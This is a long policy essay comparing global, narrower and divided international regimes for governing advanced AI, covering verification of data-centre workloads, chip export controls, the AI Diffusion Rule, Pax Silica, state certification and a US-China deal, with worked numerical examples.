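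At a declared site, inspectors still need to know what the chips are computing. The operator could declare every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample to see whether the results match. They could also use instruments that do not depend on the operator's honesty. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) tests a check based on the electric current a chip draws, using measurements from an Nvidia H200. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) covers a whole cluster by examining the traffic between its data centre and the outside world.

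These methods are still at the research stage. A good result on one chip is weak evidence that a method would work in a data center with 50,000 chips whose owner is trying to cheat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommended exercises in which experts try to evade the checks. A government would be unwise to depend on any of these methods before it has been tested in this way.

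A cruder check is to inspect the cables between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training needed much faster connections than inference did, so a data centre with slow cables could run models but not train large ones. That gap is already narrowing. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth previously needed.

All of these checks are better at catching training than misuse. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is creating a new model than to verify that an existing one isn't doing something dangerous. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence*, also acknowledged how hard it is to tell benign AI from dangerous AI. A model searching for security flaws to repair could look the same to an outside instrument as one searching for flaws to exploit.

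Controls inside the chips could replace many of the inspectors. Intel already sells processors with features that it can switch on remotely, so part of the technique exists. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that licences delivered through firmware, the basic software that controls a chip, could be ready within a year. But a well-funded owner could tamper with the licences, and the owner of an older chip could decline the update. A more secure design, still several years away, would seal each chip in a tamper-proof box with a small processor that monitors everything the chip does. Even then, an owner could evade the limit by splitting one large run into many small ones, unless inspectors added up the totals across sites.

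Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors need fewer specialized instruments if they can walk through the building and have the power cut when they are not satisfied. This is plausible, but the difficulty then becomes political, because a government has to let its main rival's inspectors into some of its most valuable buildings, including some that may be used for military work.

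### Training runs, publications and private copies

A large training run takes long enough for inspectors to act. A cluster of 10,000 H100s needs about four months to reach 10^26 operations. During those months, somebody can notice the run, demand an inspection and have the power cut before anyone is harmed.

Publication leaves no such gap, because the 140-gigabyte file in the earlier example takes only about 19 minutes to upload over a one-gigabit connection. Publication is easy to detect, but by then other people have copies. Even the 24-hour deadline for inspections in the MIRI draft is about 75 times as long as the upload.

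A private transfer may never be discovered. A developer or a thief could give the same file to a foreign agency or a criminal group on a portable drive, and satellites, chip registries and power meters would show nothing unusual. A monitor on the data centre's outside link might detect a large flow of data, but not a drive that someone carries out. Whistleblowers and spies might reveal the transfer, perhaps years later. Model locking, which isn't ready, is the only measure in either design that would make the copied file useless.

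A release rule therefore has to take effect before the model exists. A global regime could use its control over training to allow a large run only if the developer has security for the weights in place and has agreed to have the model tested before release. This would work only for new models whose training needs a large, visible cluster.

### What states would get in return

States accept restraint more readily if they get something useful in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues propose a similar exchange. Members could buy AI chips, with approval normally granted, and keep running existing AI services under supervision. Non-members would not have that right.

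A simple model shows when such a bargain holds. Suppose a member receives benefits worth *S* from shared technology and could gain *G* by cheating. If it cheats, there is a probability *d* that it will be caught, lose the benefits and suffer penalties worth *P*. Its expected loss from cheating is *d*(*S* + *P*), so it has reason to obey when *d*(*S* + *P*) is at least *G*. If the benefits are worth $10 billion, the penalties $20 billion and the gain from cheating $12 billion, the chance of detection has to be at least 40 per cent. If the chance is only 10 per cent, the penalties have to rise to $110 billion.

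For a large training run, *d* may be high enough for ordinary sanctions to work. For a private transfer of weights, *d* is close to zero, and no realistic offer or threat would make up for that. For an open publication, *d* is close to one, so the threat of punishment can deter a state that cares about *S* and *P*, but if deterrence fails, punishing the state does not remove the copies.

Sharing can also backfire when the shared technology makes cheating more profitable. Access to a hosted model increases *S* and barely affects *G*, because the provider can end it at any time. A chip factory increases both, since a state could join, build up its production and then leave. For this reason, the MIRI draft would normally allow sales of chips between members but would require the consent of the whole Executive Council for sales of chipmaking equipment.

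This inequality explains only why a member would keep its promise. A state will join only if it expects more from membership than from staying out, and safety is a poor inducement because an outsider can free-ride on it. Published models weaken the offer further, because a country that can already download a capable model for free has less reason to admit inspectors in exchange for access to a similar one. The bargain is most attractive when members have something that nobody can download, such as the newest chips or a much better hosted model.

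### The United Nations track

The United Nations offers the open membership that supporters of a global regime want, but with much weaker powers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, made up of experts, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel summarizes the evidence each year to inform policy without prescribing it, and the Dialogue lets governments and others discuss it. Their mandate covers only non-military AI.

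Neither body has authority to limit training, inspect a data centre or approve the release of a model. They can discuss compute and open weights, and a shared account of the evidence would help, because a vote works badly when everyone relies on the same faulty test. But the UN track does not itself create binding rules on either. A state that wanted the powers in the MIRI draft would have to negotiate them separately, and would then have to consider who controls them.

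### Refusal, concentrated power and delay

If a single holdout can make the rules useless, then a refusal by either the United States or China would defeat the plan. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They argue that leaders would change their minds if they understood the danger, and that less demanding steps can come first. In one possible path, the two governments would start with a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They would then exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems and warn each other of large training runs. Limits on training would come later.

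Those early steps would be worth having even if nothing followed, but they would also let a government look cooperative for years without giving up anything. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that reliable checks on chips would make agreement more attractive, because permitted work could continue while inspectors watched. That would make a treaty easier to accept, but a government would still have to want one. The reply to this objection is mostly a prediction about what leaders will come to believe, and there is little evidence for it yet.

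Critics also fear the power such a regime would have. It would know where chips are, what researchers are working on and which training runs are under way, and some designs would let it switch off hardware in other countries. Scher and colleagues admit that a government could abuse this power. They answer that the present course is worse, because the first to build an obedient superintelligence might be a company controlled by one to ten people. They would limit abuse through multilateral control, narrow powers and openness about how the regime uses them.

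That answer is strong for a reader who expects superintelligence soon. Someone whose main worry is criminals with published models would be weighing a definite concentration of power against a danger they may not believe in, and the MIRI draft would leave the criminals' models running anyway. Adding more states to the Executive Council would reduce the power of the first two but, because the council works by consensus, would also give more states a veto over inspections.

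The remaining objection is that treaties take too long. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped to deliver COVID-19 vaccines within about a year, as proof that governments can move quickly. They concede that nearly everyone wanted a vaccine, whereas states want different things from AI. The MIRI draft would let the head of its technical body change training limits immediately in an emergency, for up to 30 days, and monitoring of the largest clusters would begin on the first day. These provisions would let the regime act quickly once it existed, but they can't speed up the negotiations. If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a job that needs 10,000 chips when talks begin would need only about 1,100 two years later, and satellites may well miss a data centre of that size.

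## The case for a narrower regime

A global treaty on AI would need the consent of nearly 200 governments, although most of them neither supply advanced chips nor host leading developers. Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which dominate the chip supply chain, are under the jurisdiction of the United States, Taiwan and the Netherlands. Advocates of a narrower regime conclude that a few well-placed states should act first. Those states would need fewer inspectors, because a supplier that objects to a buyer's conduct can stop selling.

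A regime with fewer members also has fewer chances for one of them to refuse. In the earlier veto example, twenty members who each had a 5 per cent chance of refusing would all agree only 36 per cent of the time, while three such members would agree 86 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on who the members are, because two rivals that each have a 40 per cent chance of refusing would also agree only 36 per cent of the time.

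A narrower regime could be a club of chip suppliers, a system that certifies states, or a deal between the United States and China alone. They differ largely in how they treat China, the main source of open-weight models. A supplier club would mostly try to keep chips away from China, certification would admit it if it met the standards, and a two-country deal would make it a partner.

### A supplier club for chips

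The members of a supplier club agree on which goods to control and what a buyer must do to get them. They also have to stop a buyer refused by one country from simply trying the next. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how members of existing export-control groups for missiles and chemical weapons do this by telling each other which exports they consider sensitive and following a "no undercut" policy. Something similar already exists for chipmaking machines, with the United States, Japan and the Netherlands all restricting exports to China since 2023.

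A customer can also rent chips over the internet without importing any. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies check who their large customers are, record how much computing they use, and cut off those who break the rules. A cloud company could probably distinguish a large training run from inference using its billing records and basic technical data, but it could not tell whether a customer had run a particular safety test without seeing that customer's code and data. The paper also warns that AI work will move to places with weaker oversight unless many states adopt the scheme. A club therefore has to consider where its chips end up as well as who buys them.

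### The AI Diffusion Rule

The fullest attempt to control both was the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a regulation the Biden administration issued in January 2025, a week before leaving office. Until then, U.S. officials had negotiated with Gulf buyers one at a time. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got access to Nvidia chips only after months of talks, in which it agreed to sell its stakes in Chinese firms, remove its Huawei equipment and work with Microsoft. The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) explains that the new rule replaced much of this bargaining with three tiers of countries.

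| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| One | Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Almost unrestricted |
| Two | Most of the world, including India and many NATO members | About 50,000 chips per country through 2027, or double that after an agreement with Washington |
| Three | Adversaries, including China | Almost none |

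A company from a tier-two country could get more chips by accepting security checks and promising not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance. Large American cloud companies could get blanket permission to build in most countries, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. They could put no more than a quarter outside tier one and no more than 7 per cent in any single tier-two country, such as India.

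The caps would not have stopped a tier-two country from training a large model. At the speed assumed in the earlier training example, 50,000 chips in one place reach 10^26 operations in about 58 days. The same chips could also support more than 6,000 simultaneous intrusions on the scale of the Vapor Panda example, at eight chips each. The caps make more sense as a way to keep the world's largest data centres in the United States and allied countries.

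The rule also controlled weights, but only those of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. No existing model met the conditions for control when the rule came out. Exporters of such weights would have needed a licence for many destinations, and companies would have had a year to bring their data centre security up to standard. The threshold would have risen automatically as open models improved.

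The rise was automatic because guarding a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one. But it would have let the world's most permissive publisher set the limit of American control. If a Chinese laboratory had published a stronger model, the United States would have stopped controlling closed models weaker than that one. The publisher is again Weitzman's free driver, and the American regulation would have adjusted to whatever it did.

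Nvidia and Oracle lobbied hard against the rule. They had sales to lose, but they also argued that tier-two countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. Officials replied that China could not yet export advanced AI chips in large numbers because it did not have enough for itself. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and to the damage that second-tier status would do to relations with dozens of countries.

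The caps never operated, so their short history offers little evidence about whether they would have worked. One weakness in the design was that the tier-one allies received privileges under the rule but had no vote on it, so a change of government in one country was enough to end the arrangement. A club founded on a treaty or on matching national laws would take longer to set up but would be harder for one member to abolish.

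### Pax Silica

The main American-led grouping in 2026 is Pax Silica, which aims to secure the supply chains behind AI. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) lists seven countries that signed its founding declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates signed next, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). The European Commission signed on behalf of the EU in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

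ITIF counted 25 Pax Silica signatories by August. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the membership after the June summit at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan. By either count, the group has grown well beyond the few states that make advanced chips, though it still includes most of the important ones. With Taiwan and the EU included, it covers the places where Nvidia, TSMC and ASML are based. Canada attended the launch as a guest but, like Mexico, is not a member.

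These states could form a powerful supplier club, but Pax Silica does not work as one. The *Pax Silica Declaration* begins with prosperity, reliable supply chains and economic security. It also calls trustworthy AI systems essential to the signatories' security, but as a principle rather than a test that buyers must pass. Critics cited by Bean complain that the initiative is non-binding, so it could not oblige a member to refuse chips to a careless developer. ITIF's account of the initiative's work covers minerals, energy, semiconductors, manufacturing and AI infrastructure, and includes no requirement to test models or restrict their release. The National (2026) reports that one new project is for partners that ship AI supplies through Panama.

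The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, a companion document signed by thirty-five countries, leans towards lighter rules. The text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs supports "pro-innovation" regulation and a "pro-growth regulatory environment". MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. The statement does not rule out a safety condition, since a government can favour growth and still want a few dangerous models tested before release, but adding one would mean asking governments to qualify a commitment they had only just made.

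### Certifying states

Trager and colleagues propose a system whose whole purpose is to enforce a safety condition. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards, and each participating state would write them into law and enforce them on its companies. The organisation would then examine the state's laws and its ability to enforce them, and decide whether to certify the state. It would not certify companies or individual models.

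In one version, a national regulator would issue three kinds of licence. A developer would need one to operate as a company that trains models with more than, for example, 10^24 operations, and another for each such model. Data centres with more than perhaps 1,000 advanced chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers. The regulator would also control access to finished models and require security against unauthorised copying or export of their weights. A strict security standard would leave little room to publish the weights of a model above the training threshold.

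The proposal leaves inspections to national regulators because developers and their governments fear that foreign inspectors would learn how the best models work. Countries too poor to build a regulator could ask the international organisation to monitor their companies, but domestic authorities would still impose penalties.

Certified states would enforce the system by refusing imports of products whose supply chains include AI from an uncertified state. They could also refuse to export chips and AI models to that state. Aviation offers a precedent, since American authorities can ban a country's airlines if its regulator falls short of international safety standards. Trager and colleagues think trade law would probably allow similar restrictions for AI under its exceptions for safety and national security.

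They also suggest making these trade bans a condition of certification. Governments are often tempted to free-ride by leaving others to punish a violator. Under this condition, a government that kept trading with an uncertified state would risk losing its own certificate, so enforcing the ban would become easier than ignoring it.

Joining could then be worth the cost. Suppose a country makes $10 billion a year in profit from selling AI products abroad, and meeting the standards would cost it $2 billion. If certified states account for 10% of that profit, the import ban costs the country $1 billion, so it stays out. If they account for 40%, the ban costs it $4 billion, so it joins. Each new member enlarges the certified market, which gives the next country a stronger reason to join. A small group that includes some large markets could therefore start the system and still hope to make it global.

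The process can also reverse. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, others might drop the compulsory trade bans, and the system might not survive. Losing the American or European market could be enough to cause this.

The offer of chips is also less reliable than the import rule. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying advanced chips but probably not sufficient, because existing export controls also depend on other considerations. China could therefore fund a strict regulator and pass every examination, and the United States might still refuse to sell to it. Unless the chip-producing states promise to sell to certified countries, China, the system's most important potential member, has much less reason to join.

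Customs officers would also have a difficult job, because they can look up where a car was built but can't easily find out which AI model helped design it. Published models are harder still to trace, since a company in a certified state can download one without a contract or an invoice. If the ban did work, some open-weight developers would lose commercial users, which would give them a reason to care about certification. The ban would not affect criminals, because they do not submit their products for approval.

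The proposal covers only civilian AI. It excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for military or intelligence work, so a state could keep its certificate while its intelligence service used AI to break into foreign ministries.

### A deal between the United States and China

A deal between the United States and China, the two countries with the most capable developers, would need only two signatures. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known argument for their shared interest. It compares advanced AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which rival powers have tried to keep from terrorists while building their own arsenals. Neither country gains if a small group learns to make a pathogen, so both have reason to keep track of chips, protect model weights from theft and build safeguards into models.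 The paper combines this with deterrence between the great powers, in which each would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to dominate through AI.

Applied to model release, this reasoning suggests that both governments should stop their developers from publishing models above an agreed level of danger. The MIRI draft would also begin with these two governments in charge, but it would invite every other state to join and accept inspections. A two-country deal could be shorter and might come sooner. It is also the only narrower option that would directly bind Chinese laboratories. Developers elsewhere could still publish, but MIRI estimates they would need a couple of years to catch up once both leaders had stopped.

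The shared interest is narrower than it first appears. It is strong for terrorism with biological weapons, which could kill people in either country. It is much weaker for hacking, because both governments hack foreign targets themselves, and Vapor Panda had Chinese state backing. An agreement on biological risks might therefore be possible while one on cyberattacks was not. The costs would also be unequal. China gains users and influence from open models, while the leading American developers mostly sell hosted access, so Beijing could see a limit on publication as a request to give up a market. (The dialogue on AI that the two governments agreed to hold in 2026 comes up later.)

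### Substitutes and self-interest

Critics of supplier clubs say that refusing to sell chips pushes the excluded state to make its own. Huawei, for example, has had government support and a huge home market for its AI chips since American controls kept out the best foreign ones. The Carnegie Endowment noted that American leverage might shrink as China learned to manufacture advanced chips at scale. Defenders reply that a substitute still has to be good enough. A training run that needs 20,000 of the club's chips would need 60,000 substitutes a third as fast, plus the electricity to run them. That could seriously delay a developer, but it would hardly affect an attacker who needs 24 chips instead of eight.

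A club can also reduce the demand for substitutes by excluding fewer buyers. The tier-two caps gave dozens of friendly countries a reason to look for another supplier, whereas a club that sold freely to anyone who met a published standard would give them much less reason. (The evidence on how far chip controls have slowed China comes later.)

Members may also use safety as an excuse to protect their own companies. American policy gives reason to suspect this. The Diffusion Rule would have required each American cloud company to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes Pax Silica as a coalition to compete with China. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the State Department presents it as a way of "shaping markets, and advancing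 national interests".

Commercial interests support a control only while it brings in more business than it turns away. This weakens the reply that self-interest makes a club last because governments keep up controls that benefit their own industries. The Diffusion Rule doesn't support that reply either, since two large American technology companies fought it and the next government withdrew it. A published standard, applied by a body that sells no chips, would make favouritism easier to detect. It would also reduce members' freedom to favour their friends, which may be the main attraction of a club for some of them.

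### States without compute

A narrow regime also governs people who had no part in making it. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South* (2024), show how few countries could use local data centres to influence AI. They found that in October 2023, six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered customers Nvidia's AI chips at 101 locations, known as cloud regions, in 30 countries. China had 27 and the United States 22, almost as many as the other 28 countries combined. Of the nine regions with the H100, the most powerful chip in the survey, eight were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands.

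Lehdonvirta and colleagues divide the world into three groups. The 17 countries in the "Compute North", including the United States and China, have chips suited to training models. The 13 in the "Compute South" have older chips better suited to running finished models. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", with no AI chips from the companies they studied. A government in the North could require a developer to pass an audit before training a model in a local data centre. One in the South could block a model from local servers but would have little say over how it was trained. A government in the Desert could do neither, and its citizens would depend on AI that runs under foreign law.

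The census counted locations, not chips, and it left out private data centres, smaller providers and Google's own AI chips. The experts Lehdonvirta and colleagues interviewed thought counting chips would probably make the American lead look larger. Companies have also built a lot of computing capacity since 2023, so a country's category may have changed. Some countries in the Compute Desert were rich enough to buy the chips they lacked. The United Arab Emirates and Qatar had no AI chips in the census but were among the first to join Pax Silica after its founders. Taiwan appears in the Compute South although it manufactures most of the world's advanced chips, so these categories are a poor guide to which countries could form a supplier club.

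Even with these limits, the census supports the objection that a narrow regime lacks legitimacy. Educational institutions in Africa and Latin America were among the victims of the AI-run attacks described earlier, and most countries in those regions would be left out of a chip club or a deal between the United States and China. Trager and colleagues would reserve places on their proposed organisation's governing board for the states most advanced in AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for those most advanced in nuclear technology, while keeping seats for other states. They concede that a club of like-minded states could start faster, but argue that it would have less legitimacy and that outsiders would be less likely to follow its standards.

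How much excluding states matters in practice depends on what the regime needs from them. The Netherlands can refuse to export a lithography machine on its own, but catching smugglers and attackers takes help from other governments. Supporters of a global regime reasonably doubt that excluded states would keep helping. Even if those states do cooperate, the moral objection to excluding them remains, because people can fairly ask for a voice in rules that affect their safety and their access to a useful technology.

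### Holdouts that already have the weights

A chip club has very little power over a holdout that has already downloaded a capable model. An intrusion takes so few chips that a state with thousands would still have enough if its suppliers stopped selling. The Diffusion Rule did not control published weights. Certified states could refuse to buy the holdout's products, but this would not work against criminal groups or intelligence services, which do not sell products.

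A state that hopes to build large data centres might still act against attackers on its territory if it risked losing future supplies. A club could also keep the holdout from training anything better, so its old model would become less useful as defenders repaired the flaws it could find. But this works only while nobody else publishes stronger models, because the holdout could download them and run them on the chips it already has.

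## The case for dividing the task between regimes

A supplier club has little power over published models, while the global designs described earlier would require rival governments to settle chips, training, inspections and research in a single agreement. Advocates of a divided system would split the work into separate agreements, each with the members it needs.

Chip rules suit a small group of states with good inspectors, because a handful of supplier states can enforce conditions on advanced chips and foreign inspectors can check chips and large training runs. A release rule has to reach every developer able to train a dangerous model, and it depends mostly on the developer's own government acting before the weights get out. It therefore needs a great many governments to take part, each policing its own developers.

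### Proposals for several institutions

Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) sets out the general idea of dividing AI governance between regimes. In spring 2023, three founders of OpenAI proposed an agency for superintelligence modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the UN Secretary-General soon backed the idea. By March 2024, Klein and Patrick thought the search for a single institution had faded. They expected a regime complex like the one for climate change, in which UN treaties, scientific panels, development banks and coalitions of cities share the work and none is in charge of the others. Such a system can start with voluntary codes, without waiting the years it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty.

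Klein and Patrick's regime complex would have four jobs, each with different members. An expert body would assess the science. The UN would set minimum standards, while groups such as the G7 would adopt stricter ones and later invite others to join. Richer countries would share the benefits of AI with poorer ones, probably on condition that they used it safely. For security, chip suppliers might form an export-control group, and a wider group would prepare for emergencies. They expected the scientific body to come first, and the UN panel the General Assembly created in 2025 fits that forecast. Klein and Patrick say little about published weights, except that limits on models would be harder to enforce than limits on chips.

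*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives a more detailed design with four institutions. (The NPT is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.) The institutions are linked because each one rewards compliance with access to chips.

| Institution | What it would do | Who would take part | How chips encourage compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic regulation | Assess large training runs in advance, audit data centres, and approve releases | Each state with leading developers | A company that refuses cannot gather enough chips |
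| International AI Agency | Set common standards, inspect, and share benefits | Probably American allies, without China | A state that meets the standards can import chips |
| Secure Chips Agreement | Withhold large quantities of the newest chips from states that fail the standards | Mainly the chip-producing states | Suppliers stop selling to states that do not comply |
| US-led allied partnership | Train the largest models jointly in guarded facilities | The United States, its allies and leading companies | Partners share a cluster that few could afford alone |

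The design copies the nuclear system, in which members of the NPT may not export nuclear material to states that fall short of IAEA safeguards. Belfield thinks the chip agreement would need active support from only five places: the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The threat to stop selling chips remains effective because they go out of date within a few years, which limits the use of stockpiling. The suppliers would also have their own reason to act, since none of them wants a "compute haven" whose lax rules attract developers. The agency would inspect companies and data centres directly, unlike the system of Trager and colleagues, which certifies states.

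Belfield compares the joint training project to the F-35 fighter programme, which spread the cost among allies but became notorious for delays and overspending. The joint project is the least relevant of the four to harmful uses that need only local action, because it concerns who trains the largest models and does nothing about models trained by others.

The plan does not deal well with open-weight models. Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency, although Chinese laboratories publish many of the most widely used open models. Each state would approve releases for its own developers, so a Chinese developer would face only Chinese rules. Belfield also assumes that the most capable models will need ever larger training runs, which only a few giant companies can afford, and accepts that the plan would be much less compelling if this stopped being true. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about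 3 per cent of the 10^26 operations that would trigger extra scrutiny. Regulators would also test smaller models before release, but only in states that had adopted the scheme.

In *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?* (2024), Dennis, Clare and colleagues asked which of nine policy areas gain most from international cooperation. They considered whether harm crosses borders, whether companies can move to countries with laxer rules, whether some governments lack the capacity to act, and whether national systems have to work together. They found strong benefits for model evaluations, incident monitoring and the oversight of companies that provide computing power. The benefits were lower or mixed for chip distribution, data privacy and bias. The Centre for Future Generations, which collaborated on the study, concludes that governments should handle those areas nationally or with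 less international involvement.

These findings support a small group of countries for chips and larger groups for testing and incidents. They also complicate the contrast between compute and models, because a cloud company's customers can move abroad far more easily than a chip factory can. Supervising cloud companies therefore requires more member countries than regulating chip sales does.

The economic argument for splitting a problem up comes from climate policy. Barrett (2008), in *A Portfolio System of Climate Treaties*, blamed the failure of the Kyoto Protocol on weak enforcement, which gave states no incentive to take part or comply. The United States stayed out, and Canada joined but declared that it would not comply. Barrett argued that the members of a single agreement covering every gas and industry can enforce it only as well as its weakest part. He preferred separate agreements,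 each with penalties suited to its subject. Trade restrictions, for example, might work for some industries but probably not for a limit on a country's total emissions.

A single AI treaty could have the same problem. Suppose the penalty for any breach is the loss of chip supplies. Inspectors might prove that a state had hidden a large data centre, but they could rarely prove that it had passed a set of weights to its intelligence service. If members let suspected transfers go unpunished, their threat to cut off chips would become less believable for the breaches they can prove. Separate agreements would limit that damage.

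Barrett also wanted the agreements to form a system, because their subjects depend on one another. Hydrogen cars reduce emissions only if somebody makes the hydrogen cleanly. Similarly, strict conditions on chips achieve little if a developer can train a model under them and then publish it in a country with no release rule.

### One possible division

None of these works proposes the exact division below. It combines their ideas, and the last column shows what the combination adds.

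| Rule | Members | Where the idea comes from | What the combination adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions for buying advanced chips | Suppliers, with open accession | Belfield | Published conditions, a right of appeal, and a release condition for models trained on the chips |
| Minimum standard for releasing models | As many states as possible | Belfield on release approval; Klein and Patrick on minimum standards | One worldwide minimum that covers published weights |
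| Incident reporting | Every state | Dennis and colleagues; Klein and Patrick | Membership without conditions |
| Rules on use | Each state for itself | Dennis and colleagues, on privacy and bias | The same treatment for most other uses |

The suppliers would set the chip conditions because they are the states able to enforce them. Open accession would make the arrangement easier to defend, since any state could join and buy on the same terms once it met the conditions, such as licensing large data centres and checking who uses them. An article on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law site, objects that American chip controls rank countries without giving them a forum to challenge their ranking. A right of appeal would answer part of this complaint, though the suppliers would still write the conditions.

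China is the hardest case because, as Klein and Patrick point out, Western governments want both to deny it advanced chips and to encourage it to behave responsibly. As with certification, open accession could reconcile these aims only if the United States really would sell them to China.

The release standard would be a minimum because the number of developers it covers can matter more than its strictness. It might require developers to test each model for a few very dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking without supervision, and to withhold the weights of any model that has one. States could set stricter rules at home.

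Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off between a standard's strictness and its coverage. In the earlier example, twenty developers each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly publishing a dangerous model, and the chance that at least one would do so was 64 per cent. Suppose a strict standard cuts a developer's chance to 0.5 per cent but covers only ten of them. The overall risk falls to 43 per cent. A looser standard that cuts the chance to 1 per cent but covers eighteen developers lowers the overall risk to 25 per cent. The looser standard would still do slightly better than the strict one if it only halved the chance of error for the developers it covers. If two of the twenty are careless developers who have a 15 per cent chance each and stay outside either standard, the overall risk is 54 per cent under the strict standard and 40 per cent under the looser one.

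Incident reporting would be open to every state because victims, who hold much of the evidence, can be anywhere. Vapor Panda's targets were in at least 14 countries, so each government could see only part of the campaign from its own victims. Klein and Patrick thought a system for responding to AI crises might be easier to agree on in the short term than other security measures. They noted that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, already tracked AI incidents.

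Developers and cloud companies could report too. Robert Trager argues in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Importance of AI international reporting regimes highlighted at key summits* (2024) that such reporting would help reveal attempts to avoid domestic regulation. A government that sponsors attackers would have little reason to report honestly, but the attackers' victims could.

Individual states would still set the rules on use, because local courts can usually reach the people and companies using a model, and because governments disagree about which uses are acceptable. Klein and Patrick doubt that the G7 democracies could agree with China and Russia about using AI for mass surveillance.

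### A model that passes through three countries

Suppose country A has joined the chip agreement and adopted the release standard, and country B has done neither. Country C has adopted the release standard and takes part in incident reporting, but has few chips and no AI developers. A company trains a model in A and publishes it from B, and a criminal group uses it in C.

| Step | Rule that applies | Where it falls short |
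|---|---|---|
| The company rents 20,000 chips in A | Chip conditions, which make the cloud provider check its customer | A false identity might get through |
| It trains the model for 145 days | A's law, which requires a risk assessment and protection for the weights | A much smaller run might escape notice |
| It sends the weights to a subsidiary in B | The release condition attached to the chips | Without that condition, possibly no rule applies |
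| The subsidiary publishes the weights | No law in B; A can enforce the release condition against the parent company | Nobody can recall the copies |
| Criminals in C download the model and run it on eight chips they own | No chip or release rule | C may not know that the group exists |
| They break into a hospital in C | C's criminal law, and incident reporting | The hospital cannot get its stolen records back |

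An ordinary set of agreements would fail at the transfer from A to B. The chip conditions might not apply because no chip has crossed a border, and A's release rule might cover only models published in A. The release condition is meant to close this gap by requiring anyone who trains a model on the suppliers' chips to follow the minimum standard wherever they publish it. Country A could then forbid the transfer, or fine the parent company and cut off its computing afterwards. That would deter a company that plans to train more models in A, but not one that has moved its whole business to B with support from B's government.

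If the company had trained the model in B, on chips made there, no international rule would have applied before the attack. This is a serious weakness because China is a leading publisher of open models and makes its own AI chips. The division would work much better if China joined the release standard, even if it never joined the chip agreement.

C's police would have to catch the criminals, and if the victims were in a fourth country, that country's police would need C's help. A report from C could still protect others. Investigators might identify the model, warn hospitals elsewhere and trace the training back to A. The suppliers could then refuse to sell B more chips until it adopted the release standard, which would give B a reason to prevent the next publication.

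### What deployer states can enforce at home

Countries like C have more control over their own businesses than over criminals. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer, in *Global AI Governance*, call them deployer states, countries whose companies adapt and use models that developers elsewhere have trained. They argue that such a state can regulate local companies without foreign help, because the companies are within its jurisdiction. If many companies compete, none has much power over the regulator, and those that obey the law have a reason to sue rivals that break it.

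A deployer state could, for example, require hospitals to test diagnostic models before using them. The EU's AI Act applies this approach to open models. A company that builds an open-source model into a high-risk system has to follow the rules for that system, and transparency rules apply if the model interacts with people (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024). The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until December 2027 at the earliest, so there is little evidence yet about how well they work.

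Enforcement also takes money and expertise. Hacker and colleagues put the planned budget of the EU's AI Office at €46.5 million, compared with €116 million for Britain's AI Safety Institute. Poorer states have much less to spend. Fulcrum, a site covering Southeast Asia, reports that several regulators in the region lack the skills to trace who owns a data centre company and who uses its chips. Even if those countries were willing to meet the chip conditions, they would need outside help to do so.

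Deployer states have less influence over foreign developers. Hacker and colleagues suggest that these states form coalitions in technical standards bodies, which usually give each national member one vote. Under the AI Act, a company that follows recognised standards is presumed to comply with the law, so American and Chinese companies that want European customers have a reason to follow them. Hacker and colleagues admit that other countries may struggle to build a coalition as strong as the EU.

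These powers help little against harm that needs only local action, because criminals ignore product rules. A deployer state's main protections against these criminals are its police and the defences of its own organisations.

### Evasion, gaps and a later central body

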